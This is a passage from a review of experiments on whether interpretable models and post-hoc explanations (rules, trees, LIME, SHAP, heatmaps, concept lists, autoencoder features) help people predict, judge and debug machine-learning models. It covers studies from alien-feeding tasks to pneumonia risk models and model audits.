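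The procedure made it hard to detect an effect on accuracy. The researchers told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and let them take their time, so people who found a rule set difficult could compensate by working more slowly. When the researchers tried time limits in pilot studies, accuracy dropped sharply because people gave hasty answers rather than none. A nurse using a long rule set with half a minute per patient might therefore make mistakes that these participants avoided.

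The researchers also excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, which left 452 of the 600 participants in 2018 and only 367 of the 900 in 2019. This removed people who were clicking through for the money, but probably also some who found the rules hard to follow. Extra complexity might have reduced that second group's accuracy the most.

People made more mistakes on counterfactual questions than on simulation questions, and took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer them. Weld and Bansal define intelligibility in terms of counterfactual questions, so by their definition, a test that uses only simulation questions will overstate how intelligible a rule set is.

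Difficulty ratings mostly rose with response times. People may simply dislike rules that are slow to use. Lage and colleagues mention that high ratings may also partly reflect frustration about pay, because their participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people who finish faster earn more per hour.

### Tables, trees and arithmetic

Other researchers have compared whole formats. According to Lage and colleagues, Huysmans and colleagues (2011) compared decision tables, trees and rules, and found that people doing a credit-scoring task were most accurate with tables and also preferred them. A decision table is a grid that shows combinations of conditions and the outcome for each. But Lage and colleagues also cite a 1992 study by Subramanian and colleagues in which people preferred trees to tables for games. They complain that such comparisons rarely identify which property of the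 better format made the difference, so it is hard to know whether that format would also be better for another task.

Models of every format can be measured by the number of steps a person has to carry out. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) counted every arithmetic operation and comparison that a model performs for a given input. Each branching point in a decision tree adds about three operations, so the same tree can be much more tedious to follow for some inputs than for others. In their example, an input that leaves the tree at depth 5 takes 17 operations, and one that leaves it at depth 10 takes 32.

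The researchers gave 1,000 people three small models to run by hand: a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network. A logistic regression adds up weighted inputs, as a linear model does, and turns the total into a probability. A neural network feeds several such sums into further sums. For the logistic regression and the neural network, participants filled in a worksheet that took them through each multiplication and addition. Participants then had to say what the model would output if one input changed slightly. They could see their earlier working but had no blanks for redoing it. All answers were yes or no, so guessing would be right half the time. The table shows how many of the 930 participants in the analysis answered correctly.

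| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The format clearly affected accuracy here, and trees were the easiest to follow on both questions. On the changed input, people with the neural network did not do significantly better than chance (p = 0.78). People with the logistic regression did better than this group on the changed input but not significantly better on the original input, perhaps because the two worksheets looked alike.

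Participants did poorly with logistic regression, a model that many researchers regard as readable. They scored 64% on a yes-or-no question, where guessing would score about 50%, despite having a worksheet that reduced the task to arithmetic. If everyone who couldn't work out the answer guessed, only about 27% of participants worked it out. That assumption is crude, since someone who makes an arithmetic mistake isn't guessing.

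People took longer when a model required more operations, for all three kinds of model, and some spent over half an hour on a neural network. Slack and colleagues suspect that these participants persisted because they feared losing their payment. Accuracy fell clearly with the number of operations only for decision trees, although the paper's abstract suggests a more general effect. The neural networks also all needed more operations than the logistic regressions, so the data don't show whether people did worse because of the extra steps or because of the type of model.

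### Readable models in schools and housing

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people understand simple models better than black boxes in two policy settings. One set of models predicted which Portuguese students would fail their final year, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The other predicted which houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect. The study recruited 168 people who worked in school education for the first setting and 168 who worked in property rental and leasing for the second. Their jobs made them closer to real users than the crowd workers who did the alien-feeding task.

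Each participant used one readable model and one black box. The readable model was either a decision tree, shown as a diagram, or a linear regression, shown as a formula. The black box was a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, shown with or without a SHAP chart of the inputs' contributions. For each model, participants predicted its output for one student or house, then named the input that most influenced its output overall.

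People's performance did not differ significantly between readable models and black boxes on either task, but it did vary between individual models. People were best at predicting the output of a random forest, shown without the SHAP chart on the student data and with it on the housing data, and did relatively badly with the linear formula. The linear formula and the random forest with SHAP worked best for naming the most important input, and the decision tree worked worst.

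Many participants with the tree picked the input at the top of the diagram, or one at the bottom, even though the instructions told them which inputs mattered most. They evidently mistook an input's position in the diagram for a sign of its importance. Some people also misread the question and named the most important input for the particular student or house in front of them, so Bell and colleagues think these scores are probably too low.

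The black boxes in this experiment were not completely opaque, because every participant, including those with the plain random forest, saw a ranking of which inputs mattered most to the model overall. The experiment compared this ranking alone with the ranking plus a diagram, formula or chart. Its results are not evidence that a complete black box is as easy to understand as a short decision tree. A teacher might also guess that a model will flag a student with several past failures, regardless of the display. Each person made one prediction per model, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

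Bell and colleagues think the extra material confused people. In about a third of cases, participants' confusion ratings averaged 4 or more on a five-point scale. In the school setting, these participants were much worse at predicting the output, except with the plain random forest. That fits information overload, but participants rated their confusion after the tasks, so some may have felt confused because they had failed to find an answer. The groups were also small, with only 14 confused participants for the plain random forest. It is also unclear whether readable models were more confusing overall, because the paper's results section reports a significant difference in confusion while its discussion says there was none.

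Choosing a simple model may still be sensible for other reasons, and in these two settings the best readable model came within about one percentage point of the best black box in overall accuracy. But this experiment does not support choosing a linear model for a school on the assumption that teachers would find its formula helpful.

### Eight concepts or thirty-two

Image classifiers have no short formula to display, so some methods explain their predictions in terms of things visible in the picture. One explanation of the label "bedroom" adds 4.2 points for a bed, subtracts 1.5 for a coffee table, and scores 35 more concepts. Such methods can use over a thousand concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked 125 people on Mechanical Turk to use explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, or to look at ten example images per class.

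Participants who were given concepts ticked the ones they could see in a picture, and the screen added up the points for four possible labels. The researchers counted the label with the highest total as the participant's prediction of the model's output. They used only pictures for which ticking the correct concepts would produce the model's actual label, so anyone who identified all the concepts correctly would have scored 100%.

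| Explanation | Median time per picture | Concepts recognized | Model's label predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 72% | 65% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61% | 63% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 57% | 64% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | n/a | 60% |

Longer lists of concepts took more time and led people to overlook more of what was in the picture. People also seem to have rushed, since they spent about 2.2 seconds per concept with 8 concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32. Yet they predicted the label no less accurately. Perhaps the extra concepts made up for the ones they missed, or perhaps a few heavily weighted concepts, such as the bed, decided most cases. People shown example images did nearly as well in much less time. With so few participants, the difference of a few points may be due to chance.

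Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend no more than 32 concepts, but their data do not show a limit at that number. Recognition fell more between 8 and 16 concepts than between 16 and 32, and nobody had to use a longer list. They based the limit mainly on a separate question about preferences. Participants saw how often explanations of different lengths matched the model, with longer ones matching more often, and chose the length they preferred. Most chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and the researchers acknowledge that a developer looking for a bug might accept a longer list for a closer match.

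### From reading a model to judging it

The value of an easier-to-read model depends on what the reader needs to do. Slack and colleagues give the example of a lawyer whose client has received a high score from a risk-assessment model. She may want to check that the score follows from the client's record, and to argue that a small correction to the record would lower it. Their experiment tested these two tasks, so a shallow tree would be better for her than a neural network.

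The alien experiments cannot show whether shorter rules would help a doctor decide whether to accept a treatment recommendation. The aliens had no needs apart from those stated in the rules, so a recommendation that followed the rules was right by definition. Lage and colleagues say later work still has to connect their tasks to finding errors and deciding when to trust a model. The apartment experiments did measure how people handled large mistakes. Participants could simulate a model with two visible weights better than one with eight, but this brought no clear benefit when the model was badly wrong.

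The length of an explanation can affect people's decisions, sometimes for the worse. Both reports on the decision-set experiments cite a 2015 study of clinical decision support by Bussone and colleagues, who found that very detailed explanations increased trust but led to over-reliance. With short explanations, or none, people did not over-rely on the system, but they trusted it less.

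## Do explanations of single predictions help people foresee what a model will do?

The rules in the alien experiments were the whole model, so anyone patient enough could work out its output. Someone who has only a post-hoc explanation of one prediction has to generalize from it to foresee the next. In experiments, people have done so when the explanation pointed to something they could recognize in a new case, such as snow in the background of a photograph. Often, though, explanations made little or no difference to how well people foresaw the model's predictions.

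### Testing without giving away the answer

In a forward simulation test, participants predict the model's output for a new input. In a counterfactual simulation test, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, and then predict the model's output for an edited version of the input.

An explanation can give away the answer to a test question. LIME's display includes the probability that the model assigned to its prediction, so people who see it for a test case can simply read off the answer. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, imagine an explanation that encodes only the prediction. People would get every question right with it but learn nothing about how the model works. In the forward test, researchers therefore explain a set of practice cases and withhold explanations for the test cases. In the counterfactual test,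 they can leave the explanation on the screen because it concerns the original input, while the question concerns the edited one.

Participants can also do well by ignoring the model. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who knows the correct answers will predict its output 90% of the time without understanding it. Hase and Bansal dealt with this in *Evaluating Explainable AI* by choosing cases so that the model got half of them wrong. In their counterfactual test, half of the edits changed the model's prediction.

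### Film reviews and incomes

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates on two tasks. All had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The first task involved models that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The second involved models that used a person's records to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new cases. They then reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, participants also answered the same questions before and after seeing explanations. The researchers measured the effect of the explanations as the change in accuracy.

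Each participant used one of five methods on a given task. LIME listed the words or facts with the largest weights. Anchor gave a condition, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the prediction was very likely to stay the same. The prototype method showed the training example that its model treated as most similar to the case. The decision-boundary method edited the input step by step until the prediction flipped. A composite display combined all four.

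The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first two columns pool both tests, and the last two pool both kinds of data. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change (p < 0.05).

| Method | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3* | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
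| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Without explanations, people correctly predicted the income model's output 71% of the time on average, and LIME improved their accuracy. The prototype method helped with counterfactual questions. No method clearly helped with film reviews, where people's accuracy without explanations was 63%.

Two of the twenty estimates are statistically significant, and about one would be significant by chance if none of the methods worked. The 39 completed tests covered ten combinations of method and data. With only about four people per combination, most estimates are uncertain by around ten points either way, so the tests could easily have missed a modest benefit.

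Colin and colleagues also object that the same people always answered first without explanations and then with them, so practice may account for part of any gain. That would normally make the methods look better than they are. But participants in the forward test could not look back at the examples, and some reported trouble remembering what they had learned.

Participants rated how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did" on a scale from 1 to 7, but these ratings did not appear to predict their performance. On the income data, the composite display received an average rating of 5.1 but raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. In the counterfactual test on film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The range for the income data was almost the same. Hase and Bansal stress that they have not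 ruled out a relationship.

### When an explanation covers the change

Two of the film-review questions suggest why explanations sometimes helped. The model classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edited version was "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment", which the edit kept, and a smaller negative weight to "sucks", which the edit replaced with a similar word. A reader could infer that the prediction would stay positive, and it did. With LIME or the prototype method, five of six answers were correct, up from three of six.

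The other sentence was "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". The edit changed it to "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", and the prediction changed from positive to negative. Anchor's rule consisted of the word "bittersweet", which the edit had removed, so the rule did not apply. LIME gave tiny weights to all five words it listed, suggesting that nothing in the sentence mattered much. Only 7 of 13 answers were correct. An explanation can account for a positive prediction without indicating what would make it negative.

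LIME's tiny weights may reflect a model that no short list of weights can describe well. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, tried changing the model to suit the explanation. They trained it to minimise

prediction error + γ × average of (g(x′) − f(x′))²,

where f is the model, g is the linear formula that best imitates it around a case x, and x′ ranges over inputs close to x. A larger γ pushes the model towards behaving linearly in each neighbourhood, so that a linear explanation fits it better. On most of their datasets the model lost little or no accuracy. In a simplified version of a realistic task, people used explanations to change a model's prediction, and they found this easier when the model had been through such training.

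To change a prediction on purpose, a person needs some idea of how the model will respond, so the task is close to counterfactual simulation. Plumb and colleagues worked mainly with inputs such as income, where a user understands what an increase means, which isn't true of a single pixel.

### Heatmaps of cats and horses

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether an image classifier would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 pictures. Beside each picture, participants saw 12 similar ones with the classifier's results, including some of its mistakes. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for the 12 examples, but nobody saw one for the test picture.

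People with maps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, compared with 55.1% for people without them (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one picture out of 14.

Participants had the most trouble predicting the classifier's mistakes. Across all participants, predictions were correct 79% of the time when the classifier correctly found the animal, 47% when it detected one that was not there, and 37% when it missed one. Participants expected the classifier to be right two-thirds of the time, but it was right on only 6 of the 14 pictures. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that they did not design the study to compare these outcomes. The set also included no pictures in which the classifier correctly found no animal.

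The maps did change what people paid attention to. When participants listed what they thought the classifier was sensitive to, 84% of the features named by people with maps were ones a map could highlight, such as ears and legs, compared with 55% for people without maps. But a map does not show how much the score would fall if the ears were hidden. And when the classifier misses a horse, the map is nearly blank because there was little evidence to highlight.

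### Where to look and what to look for

Colin and colleagues found larger benefits in some tasks and none in another. They recruited 1,150 people through Mechanical Turk and assigned each to only one condition, so practice in one condition could not affect results in another. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the model's predictions, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted its output for seven new pictures without heatmaps. A control group saw maps that highlighted visually striking areas but were unrelated to the model, in case any map makes people look more carefully.

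One model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Another distinguished the leaves of two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape. A third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives the average accuracy over the three sessions for some conditions.

| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
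| Unrelated to the model | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Simple gradient map | 66% | 85% | 60% |

Grad-CAM raised accuracy by 20 points for huskies and wolves, the largest gain in any of these simulation tests. SmoothGrad and the simple gradient map produced significant gains of about 10 points for leaves. None of the six methods in the study helped with foxes.

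Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows people where to look but not what to look for. If the map highlights snow, people can name what they see and check for it in the next picture. If it highlights a fox's ears, they still don't know whether the model responds to the ears' shape, size or something else, and both kinds of fox have ears. The researchers measured how similar the highlighted areas looked in the two classes and found that maps were less useful when the areas looked more alike. They reached this explanation after seeing the results, and they had only three tasks. But the model's mistakes alone cannot explain why heatmaps failed in the fox task, since half of the predictions in the husky task were also wrong.

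Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps that agreed better with the model were not more useful to people. A common test of this faithfulness to the model deletes the pixels that a map marks as important and measures how far the model's score drops. Some of the methods that did best on this test were among the least useful. This is consistent with the result from Plumb and colleagues, because they made the model itself easier to describe, while Colin and colleagues compared different descriptions of the same model.

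### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) used 19 studies with 50 people each to test whether explanations help people judge a model's predictions. In the main studies, the models identified bird species, and the researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

Besides Grad-CAM, the study tested three models with built-in explanations. BagNet produces a heatmap for each species and picks the species with the most evidence. ProtoPNet matches parts of the picture to patches from training pictures, and ProtoTree arranges such patches in a decision tree.

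In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to choose the correct one. Guessing would be right 25% of the time in this second task.

| Method | Believed a correct prediction | Believed a wrong prediction | Chose the right species, model correct | Chose the right species, model wrong |
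|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72% | 67% | 71% | 26% |
| BagNet | 76% | 58% | 46% | 32% |
| ProtoPNet | 73% | 54% | 55% | n/a |
| ProtoTree | 66% | 63% | 34% | n/a |

Participants believed most of the wrong predictions that came with explanations. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but they had no comparison group without explanations, so we don't know how many wrong predictions people would have accepted anyway. They left out such a group because the species names were hidden, and without explanations participants would have had no basis for judging the predictions.

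Grad-CAM heatmaps also helped participants identify the species the model had chosen, but not the correct species when the model was wrong. In those cases, they identified the model's choice 54% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing, and the correct species only 26% of the time.

BagNet always picks the species with the strongest heatmap, so participants could in principle identify its choice from the explanations. They did so only 50% of the time when the choice was correct and 30% when it was wrong. The heatmaps for the leading species evidently looked too similar to compare by eye.

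Participants still valued explanations. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6 percentage points more accurate before they would choose it for a low-risk use, and 11 points for a high-risk one.

### What a single unit responds to

Some researchers explain a network's internal units instead of its final predictions. A unit produces a number that rises when a certain pattern is present, such as stripes or a dog's head. To show what the pattern is, researchers can adjust a synthetic image step by step to make the unit respond as strongly as possible. They can also collect the photographs that it responds to most strongly.

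*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared how well synthetic images and photographs help people predict what activates a unit in a convolutional neural network (CNN). Participants studied images that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. Guessing would give 50%. This comparison involved just ten people, but a second experiment with 23 gave the same ranking, and experts in CNNs did no better than laypeople.

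The researchers had made the task as easy as possible by choosing new photographs from the extremes of each unit's response range. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, 2021) reports a harder test, in which people predicted how covering part of a picture would change a unit's response. People were right 68% of the time with synthetic images and 60% with no images, and simpler visualizations worked about as well as the synthetic images.

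Larger networks did not have more understandable units. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested 767 units from nine networks with over 1,900 participants. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. For every network, participants were about 80% accurate with photographs and less accurate with synthetic images. None of the newer networks did better than GoogLeNet, the oldest.

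Even 80% accuracy overstates how well people understood the units, because they had learned to recognize only a unit's most extreme cases, which are a tiny part of what it does. When the researchers chose new photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's responses instead of the very top, accuracy with photographs fell sharply, and accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

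A single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's internal activity using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to one recognizable thing.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested such features from six vision models. They first found a flaw in the earlier task, in which people chose between two photographs. When they replaced the strongly activating examples with moderately activating ones that carried almost no information, people still chose correctly 60% of the time for one network and 54% for another. Participants could use the weakly activating examples to work out what the unit did not respond to. This shortcut cannot explain why photographs helped more than synthetic images, because Borowski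 and colleagues found the same advantage when people saw only one strongly activating image (73% correct with photographs and 65% with synthetic images).

In the new test, participants studied examples of a feature and then clicked on the part of a new picture where they expected it to be active. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, their median score was 86 for features from the larger of two models trained on labelled images, and between 71 and 80 for features from four more general-purpose models, including CLIP and DINOv2. People can therefore learn to locate many of these features. Participants were most confident when describing features from DINOv2, even though they scored lowest at locating them.

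The scores did not correlate with the models' performance on other tasks, although six models are too few to rule out a relationship. The scores also do not show that people could predict a model's output, which depends on many features at once.

These results do not carry over to sparse autoencoders used on language models. Researchers could show people passages that activate a feature in a language model and ask which new passages will also activate it. They would need a separate test of whether people can predict what the model will write, since someone might reliably recognize which passages activate a feature for legal language and still be unable to predict how the model will answer a legal question.

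### When another model takes the test

Human testing is expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units would cost about $25,000, and they published their data partly to help others develop automatic scores. Some recent experiments therefore use a model instead of a person for part of the work. In a second test, Colin and colleagues had people describe features in words, and a version of CLIP scored how well each description matched the pictures. CLIP was also one of the models being tested, but six other scoring models gave similar results.

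*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes simulation tests of language models' explanations of their own answers, with both human users and language models as judges. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual simulation to compare a model's free-form reasons with feature attributions put into words.

A score from a model judge can show that an explanation contains enough information to predict an output, but not that a person would find and use it. A program could have picked BagNet's strongest heatmap every time by adding up the values in each one, but people given the same heatmaps missed it at least half the time.

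## Do data scientists, clinicians and auditors gain more than laypeople?

Most participants in the experiments so far were crowd workers or students who knew little about the model's subject. Researchers who argue for access to a model's internals often have someone else in mind, such as an engineer checking a model before release or a doctor who knows the disease. Their best evidence is a pneumonia story that Vaughan and Wallach retell as an example of debugging.

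### Asthma as a protective factor

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large healthcare project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model, a list of rules learned from patient records, included the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that fewer of them died. But the project's researchers wanted predictions before anyone had decided whether to admit a patient. A hospital that trusted the rule might have sent asthma patients home without the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

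Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so random guessing would give 0.5. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients.

The researchers were sure the networks had also picked up the asthma pattern, and knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthma patients. They worried more about patterns nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, so a network might have learned to rate them as low-risk. The logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see its weight on asthma and change it.

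An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the problem, because the test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that a model scores better on such a test if it rates asthma as protective. He adds that the model would suit a health insurer as it is, but needs repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions. The asthma rule is therefore a mistake only for some uses, and a reader has to know how hospitals treat asthma to see the danger.

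Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used a dataset of 14,199 patients from the project to train the 56-component additive model that Weld and Bansal describe. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. In this model too, asthma lowered the predicted risk, and the researchers could fix this by deleting the asthma term or redrawing its graph.

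The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also get earlier and more aggressive care. A later AAAS talk abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that the rule-based system of the 1990s had no rules about chest pain or heart disease, but that the neural network had probably learned those patterns. If so, the researchers were right to fear that asthma was not the only problem.

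Another graph showed that risk was high for very low and very high heart rates but flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. They checked the records and found no patients with a recorded rate in that range. Someone had apparently treated all such rates as normal and entered them as 0, the same value used for unmeasured rates.

The pneumonia case shows that specialists can find dangerous patterns in a readable model, but it was not an experiment. No second team examined a black box for comparison, and nobody knows how many bad patterns the specialists overlooked. Even without the asthma term, the model might still underestimate the risk for some asthma patients, because the data also include wheezing and the number of other diseases a patient has.

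### The argument for readable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use inherently interpretable models for such decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. She thinks explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could do catastrophic harm, one reason being that a post-hoc explanation may misdescribe the model. Vaughan and Wallach cite evidence that some methods are also unstable, meaning that they give different explanations for similar predictions about similar cases.

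The argument depends on how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) agrees with Rudin. For high-stakes decisions, it recommends always aiming for an interpretable model as accurate as the black box, and it criticizes most people for not even trying to build one. It accepts that low-stakes uses such as online advertising are different.

The additive model met this standard on the pneumonia data. In the 1990s, however, researchers chose logistic regression over a neural network whose AUC was 0.09 higher on one dataset. They accepted worse rankings of patients so that they could check the model. Whether they chose well depends on how much harm the network's hidden patterns would have done, which nobody could measure without using it on patients.

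Vaughan and Wallach note that the financial industry relies mainly on models simple enough to understand without a separate explanation, because American law requires lenders to explain credit decisions.

The apartment-price experiments complicate Rudin's argument. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the model's weakness by reading its weights, but participants who saw the same weights usually corrected its mistakes less than participants who did not. Training is one obvious difference between the researchers and the participants, so the next question is how trained people do with a model they did not build.

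### The spike at age 38

For *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work. The researchers then planted such problems in a dataset of American incomes from 1994 and gave it to eleven other data scientists, all from one large technology company. A model used the data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

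Six participants worked with a generalized additive model and its graphs, and five with SHAP charts of a more complex model. Both models were about 90% accurate. Participants had a printed tutorial and could explore the data and the model before answering questions. The table shows how many of the eleven noticed each problem.

| Problem | What the researchers did | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Entered the average age, 38, for 10% of the high earners | 4 |
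| Duplicate categories | Split federal employees among three names for the same thing | 1 |
| Redundant inputs | Included education twice, in different forms | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Grouped working hours into bands such as 30–60 | 3 |
| Outdated data | Asked whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 |
| Too few cases for debugging | Asked for improvements based on 20 wrong predictions | 8 |

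Participants noticed the first four problems in 11 of 44 opportunities (25%), even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted and each question directed them to the relevant input. They did well on the last two problems, which they could recognize without reading a chart closely. For example, anyone who knows that the data are from 1994 can doubt that the model still works.

In both the age and heart-rate data, someone had filled gaps with a single number, which made a graph look odd. Caruana and colleagues traced the odd heart rates back to the patient records. But one of the data scientists looked at the spike at age 38 and remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on age, found that it agreed with SHAP, and gave the highest possible confidence rating.

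On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were popular or publicly available, but two participants made little use of them, one after realizing he or she did not know how SHAP calculated its values.

Kaur and colleagues gave every participant a tool, so the eleven sessions cannot show whether the charts helped. People with only the raw data might have found fewer problems, or they might have looked harder.

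### Could they read the charts?

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. Participants again saw either an additive model or SHAP. For about half of them, the researchers had swapped the input names on some charts so that the least important inputs appeared as the most important.

Participants read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's and found them less demanding. This is some evidence in favour of readable models, but the two methods were also presented through different software packages, so chart design may explain some of the difference.

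Few people understood either set of charts well. Each chart had an axis for a score, and the researchers asked what the score represented. 5.6% of participants described it accurately for charts of a single prediction, and 1.9% did for charts of one input's effect and of overall importance. Roughly half did not understand the axes at all, and many of the others just repeated the label. Some thought the scores were the model's predictions.

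Participants who saw the swapped names were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were not significantly more likely to voice suspicions, and they considered the model about as ready for use as the other participants did. Across the whole survey, 18.3% of participants gave the model a low rating for readiness and 14.2% a neutral one, so about two-thirds were willing to recommend a model trained on corrupted data.

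More experienced people read the charts more accurately and gave lower ratings for readiness. This suggests that training helps, but probably not by much. The correlation between experience and confidence in the model was −0.27, so experience accounts for about 7% of the variation in confidence. The researchers had not planned this analysis. One participant with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw nothing wrong with charts that had the wrong names on them.

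### Testers who checked the labels

An auditor often has to decide whether a whole model is fit for use. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) gave 54 people a version of this job. Participants acted as quality testers for a company that sold models for identifying dog breeds. They saw pictures with the model's predictions and heatmaps, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

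Some participants saw a sound model, and others saw models with different faults. One faulty model had learned to rely on image backgrounds, and another had learned from mislabeled examples. The table gives the median ratings for three kinds of heatmap.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

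Testers firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels. They said they did so mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong, and the heatmaps had little influence on their decision. The same was true for a model whose top layer the researchers had reset to its untrained state, and for one that had to classify breeds it had never seen.

The model that relied on the background was a better test of the heatmaps, because they did reveal this fault. In separate measurements on a model that distinguished birds from dogs, every method the researchers tried gave weight to the background. Most of the testers also noticed that the heatmap was not highlighting what they expected. Yet their ratings varied widely and some still recommended the model, so they evidently weren't sure how much this evidence mattered.

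Heatmaps reveal little about some faults, even to someone who reads them perfectly. Adebayo and colleagues trained one model on a picture with the right label and another on the same picture with the wrong label, and the two models' heatmaps looked much alike. Some methods also produced nearly the same heatmap after the researchers reset the network's upper layers. An auditor who relied on those methods could approve a broken model.

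The testers could check the predictions because most people can tell when a model has mislabelled a familiar dog. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might behave differently in an unfamiliar field. A tester who cannot tell whether a diagnosis is right may have to rely more on the heatmap.

### Cues that nobody suspects

An auditor usually doesn't know what is wrong with a model, or whether anything is. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an engineer checking a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. The model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image, and she has no reason to suspect this.

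To study this situation, the researchers built models with a known fault. For example, they added a hospital tag to all the hand X-rays of children before puberty, so that a model estimating bone age could learn to look for the tag. They also used a striped pattern and a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on a cue, they calculated

spurious score = P(model predicts class j after adding the cue | it predicted another class before),

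where j is the class that had the cue in training. If adding the tag to 100 X-rays that the model had placed in other age groups moves 90 of them to "before puberty", the score is 0.90. The researchers counted a model as faulty if its score was above 0.85 and as sound if every score was below 0.1.

When an X-ray contained the tag, heatmaps of the faulty model highlighted it, but heatmaps of the sound model often did too, although that model did not use the tag. An auditor could therefore wrongly flag the sound model. When the X-rays contained no tag, heatmaps of the faulty model did not clearly show that anything was wrong. No heatmap method reliably revealed the blurred background, even in pictures that had one.

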